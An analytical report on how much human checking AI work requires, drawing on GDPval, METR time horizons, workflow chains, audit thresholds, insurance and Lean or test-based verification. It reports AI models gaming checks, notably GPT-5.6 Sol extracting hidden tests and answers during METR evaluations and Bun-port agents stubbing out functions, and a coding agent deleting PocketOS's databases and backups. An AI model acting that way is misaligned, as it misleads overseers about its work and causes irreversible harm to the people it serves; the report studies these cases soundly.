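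GDPval's formulas also leave out the time it takes to write the request. The professionals who built the tasks supplied the full context, including where to find the relevant data and how to format the result. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. In an office, someone has to write those details down. Spending half an hour on this would lower the maximum saving to 66%.

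Firms check human work too, as when a partner reads a junior lawyer's contract or an editor reads a journalist's article. The researchers acknowledge that they left out the time this takes. If a supervisor would have spent the same 109 minutes checking the professional's version, the task takes 513 minutes without AI. A perfect model would save 404 of those minutes, so the maximum saving is 79%.

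Even the 404-minute figure is uncertain, because it rests on the professionals' own estimates and the same paper elsewhere reports an average of 9.49 hours (569 minutes) for the same 220 tasks. At 569 minutes, review takes only 19% of the expert's time.

| Assumption | Maximum speed-up | Maximum saving |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval's averages, instant and perfect drafts | 3.7 | 73% |
| The request takes 30 minutes to write | 2.9 | 66% |
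| Someone would also review the human's work | 4.7 | 79% |
| The task takes 9.49 hours by hand | 5.2 | 81% |
| Review takes half as long as grading | 7.4 | 87% |
| Review takes twice as long as grading | 1.9 | 46% |

The saving depends most on how long the review takes, which is partly up to the checker. A sensible checker would spend less time reviewing work from a model with a good record, so the maximum saving would rise as models improve.

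GDPval excludes manual labour, conversations with colleagues and anything that depends on confidential data or a company's own software, so none of this applies to such work. A reviewer might check it faster or more slowly than a self-contained document.

### Errors that the review misses

Both GDPval formulas assume that the reviewer always recognises a bad draft. However, two expert graders who compared the same pair of deliverables agreed only 71% of the time, which suggests that reviewers miss some bad drafts. Some of that disagreement is a matter of taste, but some must come from faults that one grader overlooked.

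About 3% of the losing GPT-5 drafts that the experts re-examined were catastrophic, meaning that using them could have led to a mistake such as giving a wrong diagnosis or insulting a customer. That is nearly 2% of all its drafts. If reviewers caught four in five of these, about one task in 270 would still go out with such a mistake. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the cost of these mistakes, which can be very high in some fields.

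Lijo compiled several trials in other occupations that measured how much time people save with AI when they remain responsible for the result. The times are for the whole task, including any checking, with no separate figure for checking.

One study gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were right. Measuring only time would have shown a 30% saving and missed the drop in accuracy. The consultants were free to check the model's work, but many either didn't or missed the mistake.

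Software developers have had mixed results. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. Lijo estimates that the tasks on which they could use AI took about 24% more hours in total, while METR's figure for the typical task is 19%. The margin of error is wide enough that the true effect could be close to zero. In a follow-up later that year, returning developers finished the typical task in 18% less time with AI, but only nine had returned, and METR warned that the selection of participants could have distorted the result.

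In a randomised trial, physicians using GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case than those without it, and their reasoning scored 6.5% higher. Measured by hours saved, the assistance has negative value, but a hospital might still pay for it to get the better reasoning.

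## Do longer task horizons reduce the need for supervision?

Suppose AI could do a month of work, say 160 hours, in a single run. If checking it still took 109 minutes, as it did for GDPval's graders, that would be about 1% of the original time, and people could supervise nearly everything in little time. If checking instead took 27% of the original time, as in GDPval, it would take 43 hours. Longer task horizons therefore reduce the share of time spent on supervision only where checks stay short as the work gets longer.

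### How long the horizons are

METR estimates an agent's horizon by running it six times on each task and fitting a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a skilled person needs. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours and that only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long.

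METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Citing reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the task horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

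These are mostly 50% horizons, and the 80% horizon is much shorter. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours at 50% and just over one hour at 80%, though a correction in March lowered recent estimates somewhat. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam gives an 80% horizon of about four hours for Mythos Preview. A firm that can tolerate one failure in five therefore has to delegate much shorter tasks than the headline figures suggest.

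The growth of the horizons is better established than their level, which a firm needs to know when deciding how much to delegate today. METR treats the time people needed for each task as exactly known, although some tasks had few or no successful human attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for that uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

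### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and could not settle on a time horizon, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests used to score it. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

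| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. That interval is so wide because discarding the cheating runs leaves several of the most informative long tasks with no data. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, so 270 hours is surely an overestimate of what it could do without cheating.

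The comparison between 11.3 and 270 hours is relevant to supervision because automatic scoring alone would have produced the longer horizon. The cheating runs passed, so getting the shorter one requires someone to check how the model got its answers. METR flags suspicious runs partly by hand and partly with language models and keyword searches, and then several human reviewers examine them and decide whether to change the score. This checking is part of the reason an evaluation usually takes one to two weeks.

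A company that accepted any program that passed its tests would be counting cheating as success. Most offices don't hide test suites for an agent to find, and METR thinks the wording of a task affects how often a model cheats, so Sol's cheating rate in METR's tests may not carry over to ordinary work. But the episode weakens the assumption that a longer software task stays easy to check as long as it ends in a test. If the agent may have cheated on the test, the checker also has to review what it did along the way, and a longer run leaves more to review.

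### One check for many steps

An agent that works for days before anyone looks is carrying out a chain in the sense of Demirer and colleagues. Their model has a simple cost formula. If the AI succeeds at each step with probability q₁, q₂ and so on, and a person needs time t to check the last step, the expected human time for the whole chain is

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ).

The worker checks the final output, and if it is wrong, she has the AI redo the whole chain of steps and checks again. Each added step lowers the chance that the chain succeeds but doesn't make each check longer. Better AI raises the chance of success on every step, especially the steps that are hard for it.

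Their example, in which a chain needs 15.6 units of worker time and the best step-by-step arrangement needs 35.4, uses these numbers:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | Chance that the AI succeeds | Cheapest way to do it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | By hand, 25 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | By hand, 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | AI with a check, 4.4 |

The AI gets all three steps right with probability 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90, or about 26%. The worker therefore checks about 3.9 attempts on average, at 4 units each, for a total of 15.6. She hands over even the second step, which she does better than the AI, because doing it herself would mean checking the first step separately.

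Nearly all of the saving comes from the first step. Checking that step takes as long as doing it, so AI saves no time there if someone has to check it separately. In the chain, the worker neither does the step nor checks it separately. This is also the most doubtful part of the example, because it assumes the worker can spot a mistake in that step by spending 4 units checking the output of another. If the first step were collecting sales figures and the last were drawing a chart, a quick look at the chart would not show that a figure was wrong. The chain still saves time only if each check takes less than about 9 units. That allows about 5 units more than the example assumes, to cover two steps that would take 28.5 units to check on their own.

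The formula also assumes that the worker always notices a failed attempt. If she missed one failure in five, about 37% of the results she accepted would be wrong, because the chain fails about three times in four. For a checker who missed failures at the same rate but reviewed work that was right nine times in ten, the share would be about 2%.

When AI steps are chained, the order of the work matters. In another example, Demirer and colleagues take two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the steps alternate, the fastest arrangement uses no AI. If the two easier steps are adjacent, one check covers both, AI does half of the steps, and total time falls from 28 units to about 24. AI needs a success rate of 75% to be worth using on an isolated easy step, but only about 61% on a pair. A small improvement in AI can therefore remove several checks at once in one workflow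 and change nothing in another.

To see whether actual work follows this pattern, the researchers combined ratings of what AI can do with Anthropic's data on what people use Claude for. They took the order of steps from a catalogue of business processes documented by practitioners, and for ordinary occupations they had a language model put the tasks in order. In both cases, AI-executed steps are next to each other far more often than they would be by chance. The same kind of step is also more likely to be done by AI in workflows where AI does the neighbouring steps. When the steps suited to AI are scattered through a workflow, AI does a smaller share of them.

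These patterns fit the model, and comparing similar steps across workflows helps rule out the possibility that AI steps cluster only because neighbouring tasks resemble each other. But the data record which steps AI carried out, not how many checks people made between them. A worker who reads the output after every step and then pastes it into the next request would produce the same clusters.

### How review time changes with the horizon

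The following illustration is an original calculation, not a published result. It treats a long job as a chain of many small, equally difficult steps, so an agent's chance of failure is the same in every hour of work. Let h be the 50% horizon and t the length of the piece that a person delegates, both in hours of skilled human time. The agent then succeeds with probability 2^(−t/h), and on average it needs 2^(t/h) attempts. If the person spends a fixed time v checking each attempt and always recognises a failure, the human time per delegated hour is

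v × 2^(t/h) / t.

Longer pieces of work spread each check over more hours, but they fail more often. If the task horizon is h and a check takes time v, human time per delegated hour is lowest when each piece has length t = h / ln 2, or 1.44h. At that length, 37% of attempts succeed and each delegated hour takes 1.88 × v/h of human time. With a half-hour check, that is about 0.24 hours when the horizon is 4 hours and about 0.06 hours when it is 16. Excluding the time to write requests, the supervised share, measured by hours saved, rises from 76% to 94%.

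The result is very different if review time grows with the length of the work. Suppose a check always takes 27% of the time the work would have taken by hand, as in GDPval. The human time per delegated hour is then 0.27 × 2^(t/h), which never falls below 0.27, however long the horizon. Review probably more often combines a fixed time to get oriented with time that depends on the length of the work.

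| 50% horizon | Half-hour check, best length of piece | Half-hour check, human hours per delegated hour | Half an hour plus 10% of the length, at its best piece length | 27% of the length, eight-hour pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 5.8 hours | 0.24 | 0.45 | 1.08 |
| 16 hours | 23 hours | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 64 hours | 92 hours | 0.015 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

If review time is proportional to the length of the work, supervising an AI with a 4-hour horizon on an eight-hour job takes longer than doing the job by hand. With a 64-hour horizon, supervision takes 0.29 hours per hour of work, and a further hundredfold increase in the horizon would save almost nothing. Even a check that takes half an hour plus a tenth of the time the work would take by hand requires more than ten times as much human time at a 64-hour horizon as a fixed half-hour check.

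The best size of job to delegate also depends on how review time scales with the job. If each review takes a fixed time, a manager should hand over jobs so large that most attempts fail, but if it grows with the job's length, small pieces that nearly always succeed are better.

Few managers would want the large jobs, because checkers miss some mistakes. If a checker misses one failure in five, about 26% of the results she accepts at the 1.44h length are wrong. If she delegates pieces short enough for the agent to succeed 80% of the time, only about 5% are wrong, but she spends roughly twice as much time checking per delegated hour. This makes the 80% horizon the better guide for most offices. For Mythos Preview, whose 80% horizon is about four hours, a half-hour check on each attempt takes about 0.16 hours per delegated hour.

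Sol's three horizons also imply very different amounts of supervision. With half-hour checks, the 11.3-hour horizon implies about five minutes of human time per delegated hour, and the 270-hour horizon implies about 13 seconds. Anyone relying on the 13-second figure would have missed the cheating in their checks.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that AI agents fail at a constant rate as they work through a task, after finding that this fitted METR's data on how success falls as tasks get longer. He compared the pattern to radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon as the half-life, so an agent with a one-hour horizon would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Ord presented this as suggestive. He found it surprising for an agent that reasons, because it means an agent halfway through a job is no less likely to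 go wrong in the next hour than it was at the start.

Gus Hamilton later fitted the same data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change over time. He found that the rate fell as the task went on, for the best models as well as for people, though much more steeply for people. A constant rate fits the data about equally well, but Ord has since said that Hamilton is probably right. The two curves differ most on long tasks, and METR has few of those. At four times the horizon, a constant rate gives a 6% chance of success, and a Weibull curve in the middle of Hamilton's range gives about 16%.

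Using that Weibull curve in the illustration raises the best piece length from 1.44 to 2.8 times the horizon and lowers human time per delegated hour from 1.88 × v/h to about 1.49 × v/h. Doubling the horizon halves the human time under any curve in which success depends only on the ratio of task length to horizon.

A more serious problem is that failures are not spread evenly across tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The illustration assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last. But if GPT-5 succeeds on the mixed tasks half the time, a second attempt after a failure would work only about one time in six, because most tasks that fail once are ones it always fails.

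A sensible worker who knows this would stop retrying failed jobs and do them herself. One example is an eight-hour job with a half-hour check and a constant failure rate, where she redoes every failure by hand.

| 50% horizon | Chance that the agent fails | Human hours per delegated hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 75% | 0.81 |
| 16 hours | 29% | 0.36 |
| 64 hours | 8% | 0.15 |

Longer horizons still help a great deal. Redoing failed jobs takes up about 92% of the human time at a 4-hour horizon but only about 57% at 64 hours, and the half-hour check takes up the rest. If the worker could tell in advance which third of the tasks the agent always gets right, she could hand over only those and hardly ever have to redo one. She might learn this from experience with a particular kind of task, but not from a horizon averaged over all tasks.

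### Which kind of check does real work need?

METR's tasks are easier to check than most work because they come with clear instructions and a computer can score them. When METR scored agents' work as a whole instead of by automatic tests, performance dropped substantially, evidently because work that passed the tests still had faults a person could find.

The November update adds work of the harder kind. Some of the new tasks asked models to design evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, gives a reason for the gap. Developers train models by rewarding them for success, which works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can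 check the answer. It works less well where success is slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. If so, horizons will grow fastest on work that is already easy to check and slowest on work that needs a person's judgement.

The Remote Labor Index, introduced in October 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, covers a wider market, with 240 paid freelance projects such as animations, architectural drawings and small games. Reviewers compare each result with what a professional delivered and decide whether a client would accept it. In the first round the best agent, Manus, met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. Models have improved greatly since, so the score is a poor guide to current ability. The scoring procedure is less outdated. People judged the results because no automatic test could, and clients would still have to watch the videos and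 inspect the drawings even if an agent completed far more of the projects.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed human intervention.

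In the illustration, a person looks only at the finished result, but here people stepped in during the work. If the tasks they helped with would otherwise have failed, their help at least doubled the number of long tasks that succeeded. A researcher who spends ten minutes correcting an agent's course may prevent a day of useless work, and letting the agent finish and then trying again would take her more time to review.

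On 18 November a second post under the same title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), gave success rates for tasks that agents completed without help:

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Work done "without help" may still be supervised, since someone may check the result before using it. If researchers spend half an hour checking each attempt at a six-hour task and simply retry after a failure, the human time per delegated hour would have fallen from 0.64 hours in March to 0.24 in October. If each check takes 27% of the task's length, it would have fallen from about 2.1 hours, much slower than working by hand, to 0.77.

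Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, in which a model learns from data, but only 35% of assignments to launch one and 25% of those to write software for serving models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents needed close supervision because work that looked complete could contain mistakes that took substantial effort to correct.

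OpenAI's researchers nevertheless run far more agent work than they could read closely. In October each ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent time per calendar day, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If every hour took 27% as long to review, review would take more than twelve hours a day, so their checks must be much shorter than GDPval's for at least part of the work. Some of the work, such as watching a training run, probably produces little to read, and some may not be checked at all.

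Naam argues from these figures that forecasters have badly overestimated what agents can do in practice. He puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates that convert models' general benchmark scores into METR horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure, or roughly nine hours, and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap was expected, because METR times people who are new to a project and an expert who knows it might finish up to ten times faster. Naam argues that the remaining gap is still large.

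His 16 minutes already include an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. An 80% horizon is very sensitive to such problems. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its horizon will look short even if it is good at long tasks. The success rates above are less sensitive to them, and they imply a 50% horizon of around three hours at OpenAI, a small fraction of the working week in METR's update.

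If the failure rate is constant, the rises between March and October also suggest that the 50% horizon nearly doubled in seven months, about half as fast as METR's latest trend. OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. The underlying growth was slower if they learned to pick work that suits the agents, and faster if they began handing over harder work.

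## When does it pay to stop checking?

OpenAI's researchers probably leave some of their AI's work unread. Whether it is sensible to leave AI's work unread depends on how often the work is wrong and how much a mistake costs. Lijo reduces the decision to four numbers.

### The threshold

A draft is wrong with probability q. If it is wrong, a person who checks it needs k minutes on average to find the error and R minutes to repair it. An error that nobody finds takes up c minutes later, often of someone else's time.

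The first minute of checking has a chance of about q/k of turning up an error. Finding one saves c − R minutes, because the repair still takes time. The minute is worth spending only if q × (c − R) / k is more than one, so checking pays only if

q > k / (c − R).

In Lijo's example, checking a draft takes 5 minutes, repairing an error takes 10, and undoing one that is missed takes 600. Catching an error therefore saves 590 minutes. On average, checking saves time only when the model makes a mistake in more than 5/590 of its drafts, or about 0.85% (one in 118).

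Each minute of checking is worth less than the one before, because a draft that has passed ten minutes of checking is probably sound. The checker should stop when the chance that the draft still contains an error has fallen to the threshold, which happens after k × ln(q / threshold) minutes. The table applies this rule to the example, and its costs include checking, repairs and later damage from missed errors.

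| Drafts that contain an error | Best checking time | Errors that escape after the best check | Expected cost per draft, best check | Expected cost per draft, no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% | 25.8 minutes | 180 minutes |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% | 18.3 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 0.85% | 11.6 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% | 5.9 minutes | 6 minutes |
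| 0.5% | None | 0.5% | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |

Above the threshold, a better model speeds up the work but doesn't reduce errors in the finished drafts. The checker spends less time on better drafts, so 0.85% still go out wrong. A better model improves quality only once checking has stopped altogether. Making errors easier to find does improve quality while checking continues. If each figure in a draft came with a link to its source and k fell from 5 minutes to 2.5, only 0.42% of drafts would go out wrong.

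Near the threshold, it hardly matters whether a draft is checked. At an error rate of 1%, the best check saves about four seconds per draft compared with no check. The large losses come from leaving bad drafts unread and from reading very good ones closely out of habit.

The battery report has a much higher threshold because its errors are hard to find. If a two-hour check catches four errors in five, k is about 75 minutes. If each missed error takes ten hours to fix, the threshold is roughly 12.6%, so an analyst whose drafts are wrong one time in ten should send them out unread. If each takes thirty hours, the threshold drops to about 4.2%, and she should check each draft for 65 minutes instead of two hours. GDPval's 73% ceiling on savings applies only when someone has to read every draft, so it doesn't apply to work below the threshold.

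### What happens when people overrate the model

How long a checker spends on a draft depends on what she believes the error rate is. Suppose one draft in ten is wrong but she thinks it is one in a hundred. She checks for less than a minute instead of twelve, and her firm's time records show a saving of about 12 minutes per draft, including the repairs she no longer makes. But the share of drafts that go out wrong rises tenfold, to 8.5%, and the extra errors later waste about 46 minutes per draft, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A checker who instead overestimates the error rate tenfold wastes only about 7 minutes.

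In one experiment, management consultants worked faster with GPT-4 but were more often wrong. Lijo takes the time saved by consultants with some training, divides it by the increase in wrong answers, and finds that the AI saved time overall only if someone could correct a wrong answer in under about 47 minutes. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, but people who judged its accuracy correctly might also have checked little, because a wrong answer in an experiment has few consequences for them.

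### How many clean audits it takes to stop

To measure a model's error rate on the firm's own work, a firm has to check a sample of drafts thoroughly and count the mistakes. If n audited drafts contain none, the firm can be 95% confident that the error rate is below roughly 3/n. To show that the rate is below a given threshold, the firm therefore needs to audit about 3 divided by the threshold drafts and find no mistakes. For a threshold of 0.85%, that means 352 drafts.

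A model that is good enough to go unchecked can still fail this test. One that is wrong in 0.5% of drafts, for example, has only a 17% chance of getting through 352 audits without a mistake. If the error rate is 0.1%, the chance is 70%. A firm that allowed one or two mistakes would need a larger sample to reach the same confidence.

The audits are less of a burden than they seem if the firm already reads every draft, because thorough reviews can count as audits. In the example, an auditor needs about 15 minutes per draft to find 95% of the errors, so 352 audits take 88 hours. The result holds only for that kind of task, and only until the firm changes the model. The leading developers have been releasing new models every few months.

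### Which results survive if the assumptions fail

Lijo assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that a checker is equally likely to find it in any minute, and that repairs always work. He also assumes that the checker reads the whole draft and sets her checking time in advance, choosing the time that minimises total minutes, including those she won't spend herself.

The constant escape rate of 0.85% is the most fragile result. If errors are easy to find at first and then much harder, or the reverse, the rate changes as the model improves. If the checker stops at the first error, the rate is 0.60% when 30% of drafts are wrong and 0.84% when 2% are, so slightly more errors get through as the model improves.

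The conclusion about over-trust is more robust because it holds for any pattern of detection. A checker who overrates the model spends at most as much time as a well-informed one and lets through at least as many errors. The number of audits needed also doesn't depend on how people search, but it does assume that the audits are accurate and the drafts are independent of each other. Auditing ten reports built from the same flawed spreadsheet provides closer to one audit's worth of evidence than ten.

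The assumption about whose minutes count is the least realistic. An employee who sends out a bad draft may never hear of it.

### When the checker does not bear the loss

*Delegation and Verification Under AI*, by Lingxiao Huang, Wenyang Xiao and Nisheeth Vishnoi, models a worker whose interests differ from her employer's. She can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI without checking the result, or delegate it and check, and she picks whichever option suits her best. Her employer gains more than she does from success and loses more from failure, but bears only part of the burden of her effort.

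Small changes can make a worker switch abruptly between the three choices. Someone who becomes slightly slower at the task, or gets slightly better AI, may go straight from doing all of it by hand to using AI without checking its output.

Better AI can therefore lower the quality of the work. In the paper's illustrative example, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks by hand and the AI at 65%. A worker who is quick at the job but poor at spotting AI's mistakes still prefers to work by hand. If the AI improves to 70%, the effort she saves makes it worthwhile to delegate everything unchecked, and the success rate falls from 75% to 70%. Her own pay-off rises from 3.5 to 3.8, while her employer's falls from 7.2 to 6.2. She makes this choice without misjudging anything, and she would delegate even more readily if she overrated the AI.

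Workers who are good at finding errors gain from the same AI, so the paper predicts a widening gap between strong and weak checkers. Employers can narrow the gap by rewarding checking directly, if they can observe how much people check.

The evidence from real work is thin. Huang and colleagues fit their model to one clinician reading 38 sets of chest X-rays. The clinician alone matched the experts on 17 cases, the AI alone on 14, and the clinician with the AI on 15, in about a third less time than the clinician alone. This fits the model, but a difference of two cases is too small to prove anything, and the paper presents the exercise as a way to estimate the model's parameters, not as a test of it.

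### The price of an escaped error

Everything so far has taken c as given, but c varies far more between jobs than the other numbers do. The next table keeps k at 5 minutes and R at 10.

| Cost of an escaped error | Error rate below which checking stops paying | Clean audits needed to certify it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10% | 29 |
| 10 hours | 0.85% | 352 |
| 100 hours | 0.08% | About 3,600 |
| 1,000 hours | 0.008% | About 36,000 |

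A firm could plausibly certify AI for the work in the first two rows. But few firms produce 36,000 similar documents in the lifetime of one model, so firms may never get direct evidence that checking is unnecessary for the most expensive errors.

Reversible errors tend to be near the top of the table. A client who receives a wrong growth rate can get a corrected report, and the harm is mostly the delay until somebody notices. Other errors can't be corrected afterward. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* describes a coding agent that deleted the production databases of the company PocketOS in April 2026. The deletion took nine seconds and destroyed the backups too, and the newest surviving copy was three months old. For such actions, only a check beforehand has any value, and the cheapest one may be withholding a permission from the agent.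 The PocketOS agent's access token allowed it to do far more than its job required.

Some losses fall on people outside the firm. Suppose an escaped error wastes 600 minutes in all, but the firm loses only 60 of them. The firm then gains from checking only if more than 10% of drafts are wrong, so it will rationally leave drafts unread when 9% are wrong. The firm loses an average of 5.4 minutes per unread draft, while the total loss, including the firm's, is 54 minutes. A proper check would reduce that total to about 18. Catalini and colleagues expect this to happen across the economy, with firms keeping the gains from unchecked AI and spreading the losses to others. Measured output would then overstate what the AI is worth.

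Courts can make the firm bear part of the loss. AI Central's *The coverage gap* gives two cases. Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented for a bereaved passenger. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, is seeking more than $110 million from Google. It alleges that AI summaries in Google's search results made up a lawsuit against it, costing it $25 million in sales in 2024. Lawsuits over generative AI are becoming common. PropertyCasualty360 (2026) counts more than 700 by late 2025, on matters from copyright to bodily injury, and notes that new state laws let people sue over algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes.

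Developers bear costs of their own, and in 2026 several paused training, testing or releases after agents acted outside their authorised scope.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance would turn c into a price, but insurers are still deciding which AI losses to cover. Until recently most policies did not mention AI, so they covered its mistakes by default. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports on research warning that insurers may owe money for losses they never priced. In January 2026 the organisation that writes standard policy forms for American insurers issued wording that excludes injury and property damage caused by generative AI from general liability cover. Fenwick, a law firm, finds that insurers address AI more often by excluding it than by agreeing to cover it.

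Where insurers do offer cover, the limits can be low. According to The Stack, a $5 million policy for professional mistakes might pay at most $25,000 for mistakes involving AI. At GDPval's rate of $86 for a 109-minute review, $25,000 would pay for about 530 hours of an expert's time. A company whose agent destroyed its customer records would bear nearly all of the loss itself.

Some insurers sell policies written for AI. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that Armilla, a specialist, tests a client's AI before agreeing to insure it and avoids medical diagnosis and mental health. The Stack adds that Armilla's cover is unlikely to pay for a single mistake. It pays when a system does worse than expected over time, for example if its error rate rises from 5% to 15%. In terms of the threshold, the client still pays for ordinary escaped errors, and Armilla insures the client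 against being wrong about q.

Another insurer, Cowbell, announced a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses in November. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes it as standalone cover for companies whose AI agents act on their behalf. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* adds that it starts on 1 January 2027 and applies when agents exceed their authority or act without a required approval, including misdirected payments and the cost of correcting output. An insurer that distinguishes approved from unapproved actions has a reason to ask how its clients approve them. Cover for unsupervised agents could therefore still depend on people supervising the important steps.

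Insurers worry most about many losses at once. *The New AI Coverage Fight*, in National Law Review, points out that a careless employee sends one bad email, but a system can make the same mistake with every customer before anyone notices. An executive at the insurance broker Aon, quoted by AI Central, thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. A fault in a widely used model that set off thousands of claims together would be much harder to cover. The threshold formula misses this risk because it treats the risk in each draft as independent. Reading even a few drafts a week would catch a repeated mistake early, which is a good reason to keep sampling after the formula no longer recommends a check.

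### Tests and formal proofs

A firm can also lower the error rate by having a machine check the work before any person does. If the machine's approval is final, the work is unsupervised in the sense used here, no matter how thorough the check is.

Mathematics offers the strictest kind of check. Lean is a program that verifies, line by line, a proof written in its formal language. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced solutions to ten open problems. People turned the arguments into manuscripts with help from the model that had found them, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each. Quartz (2026) reports that the proofs contain none of the placeholders that Lean uses for unproved steps. A mathematician who wants to rely on such a result doesn't need to read the proof, but she does need to confirm that the formal statement means the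 same thing as the original problem, which is usually much quicker.

Experts still need to check proofs written in ordinary prose. In February, OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of its attempts at a set of research problems was hard to establish without expert review. In October it released 722 more mathematics manuscripts, many with formal proofs in Lean, and cautioned that results without them could contain errors. Specialists would need years to read hundreds of research papers, so how much of this work other mathematicians can use soon depends on the formal proofs.

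Software has tests, which are weaker because they cover only the cases someone thought to include. The most detailed example of how much tests can do is Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, and that he used an unreleased Anthropic model.

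The original had 535,496 lines of code. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the work cost about $165,000 at list prices. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the first complete draft took about two days, and none of it ran. The agents then worked through the compiler's errors and the failures in Bun's test suite, which makes nearly 1.4 million checks on one of the platforms Bun supports. Since the tests were written in a third language, they worked unchanged on the new version. Sumner merged the code once every test passed on every platform.

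He couldn't have read a million new lines in 11 days, and didn't try. He spent three hours planning with Claude, watched the agents' output for most of the period, compared much of the old and new code side by side, and confirmed that the tests were really running. When something went wrong, he changed the agents' instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. At one stage, when functions would not compile, the agents replaced them with empty stand-ins, which would have passed a check that only tested whether the code compiled.

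Sumner estimates that the port would otherwise have taken three engineers about a year. That suggests a saving of well over 90% of the human time, but it leaves out the work after the merge, including 11 rounds of automated security review and human review of further fixes. The port also introduced 19 known faults that the tests had missed, all since repaired. Several came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. In one case, a step the program needed was inside a safety check that Rust removes from finished software, so the code worked in the developers' version but failed in the released one. However, the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one.

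Few jobs are as easy to check. The old program defined what the new one should do, and Bun's developers had spent years writing the tests. The merged code also went out in a preview version first, so a fault could be fixed before it reached every user. For errors that a test covers, k is close to zero, but a test suite doesn't catch the others, and work such as forecasting the battery market has no test suite.

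### AI reviewers

For work without tests, a firm can ask a second AI to review what the first one wrote. Sumner did this as well, using two more copies of Claude to review every change. They did not see the first copy's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong. They caught errors in code that compiled and looked plausible, including one that would have made the program release the same piece of memory twice.

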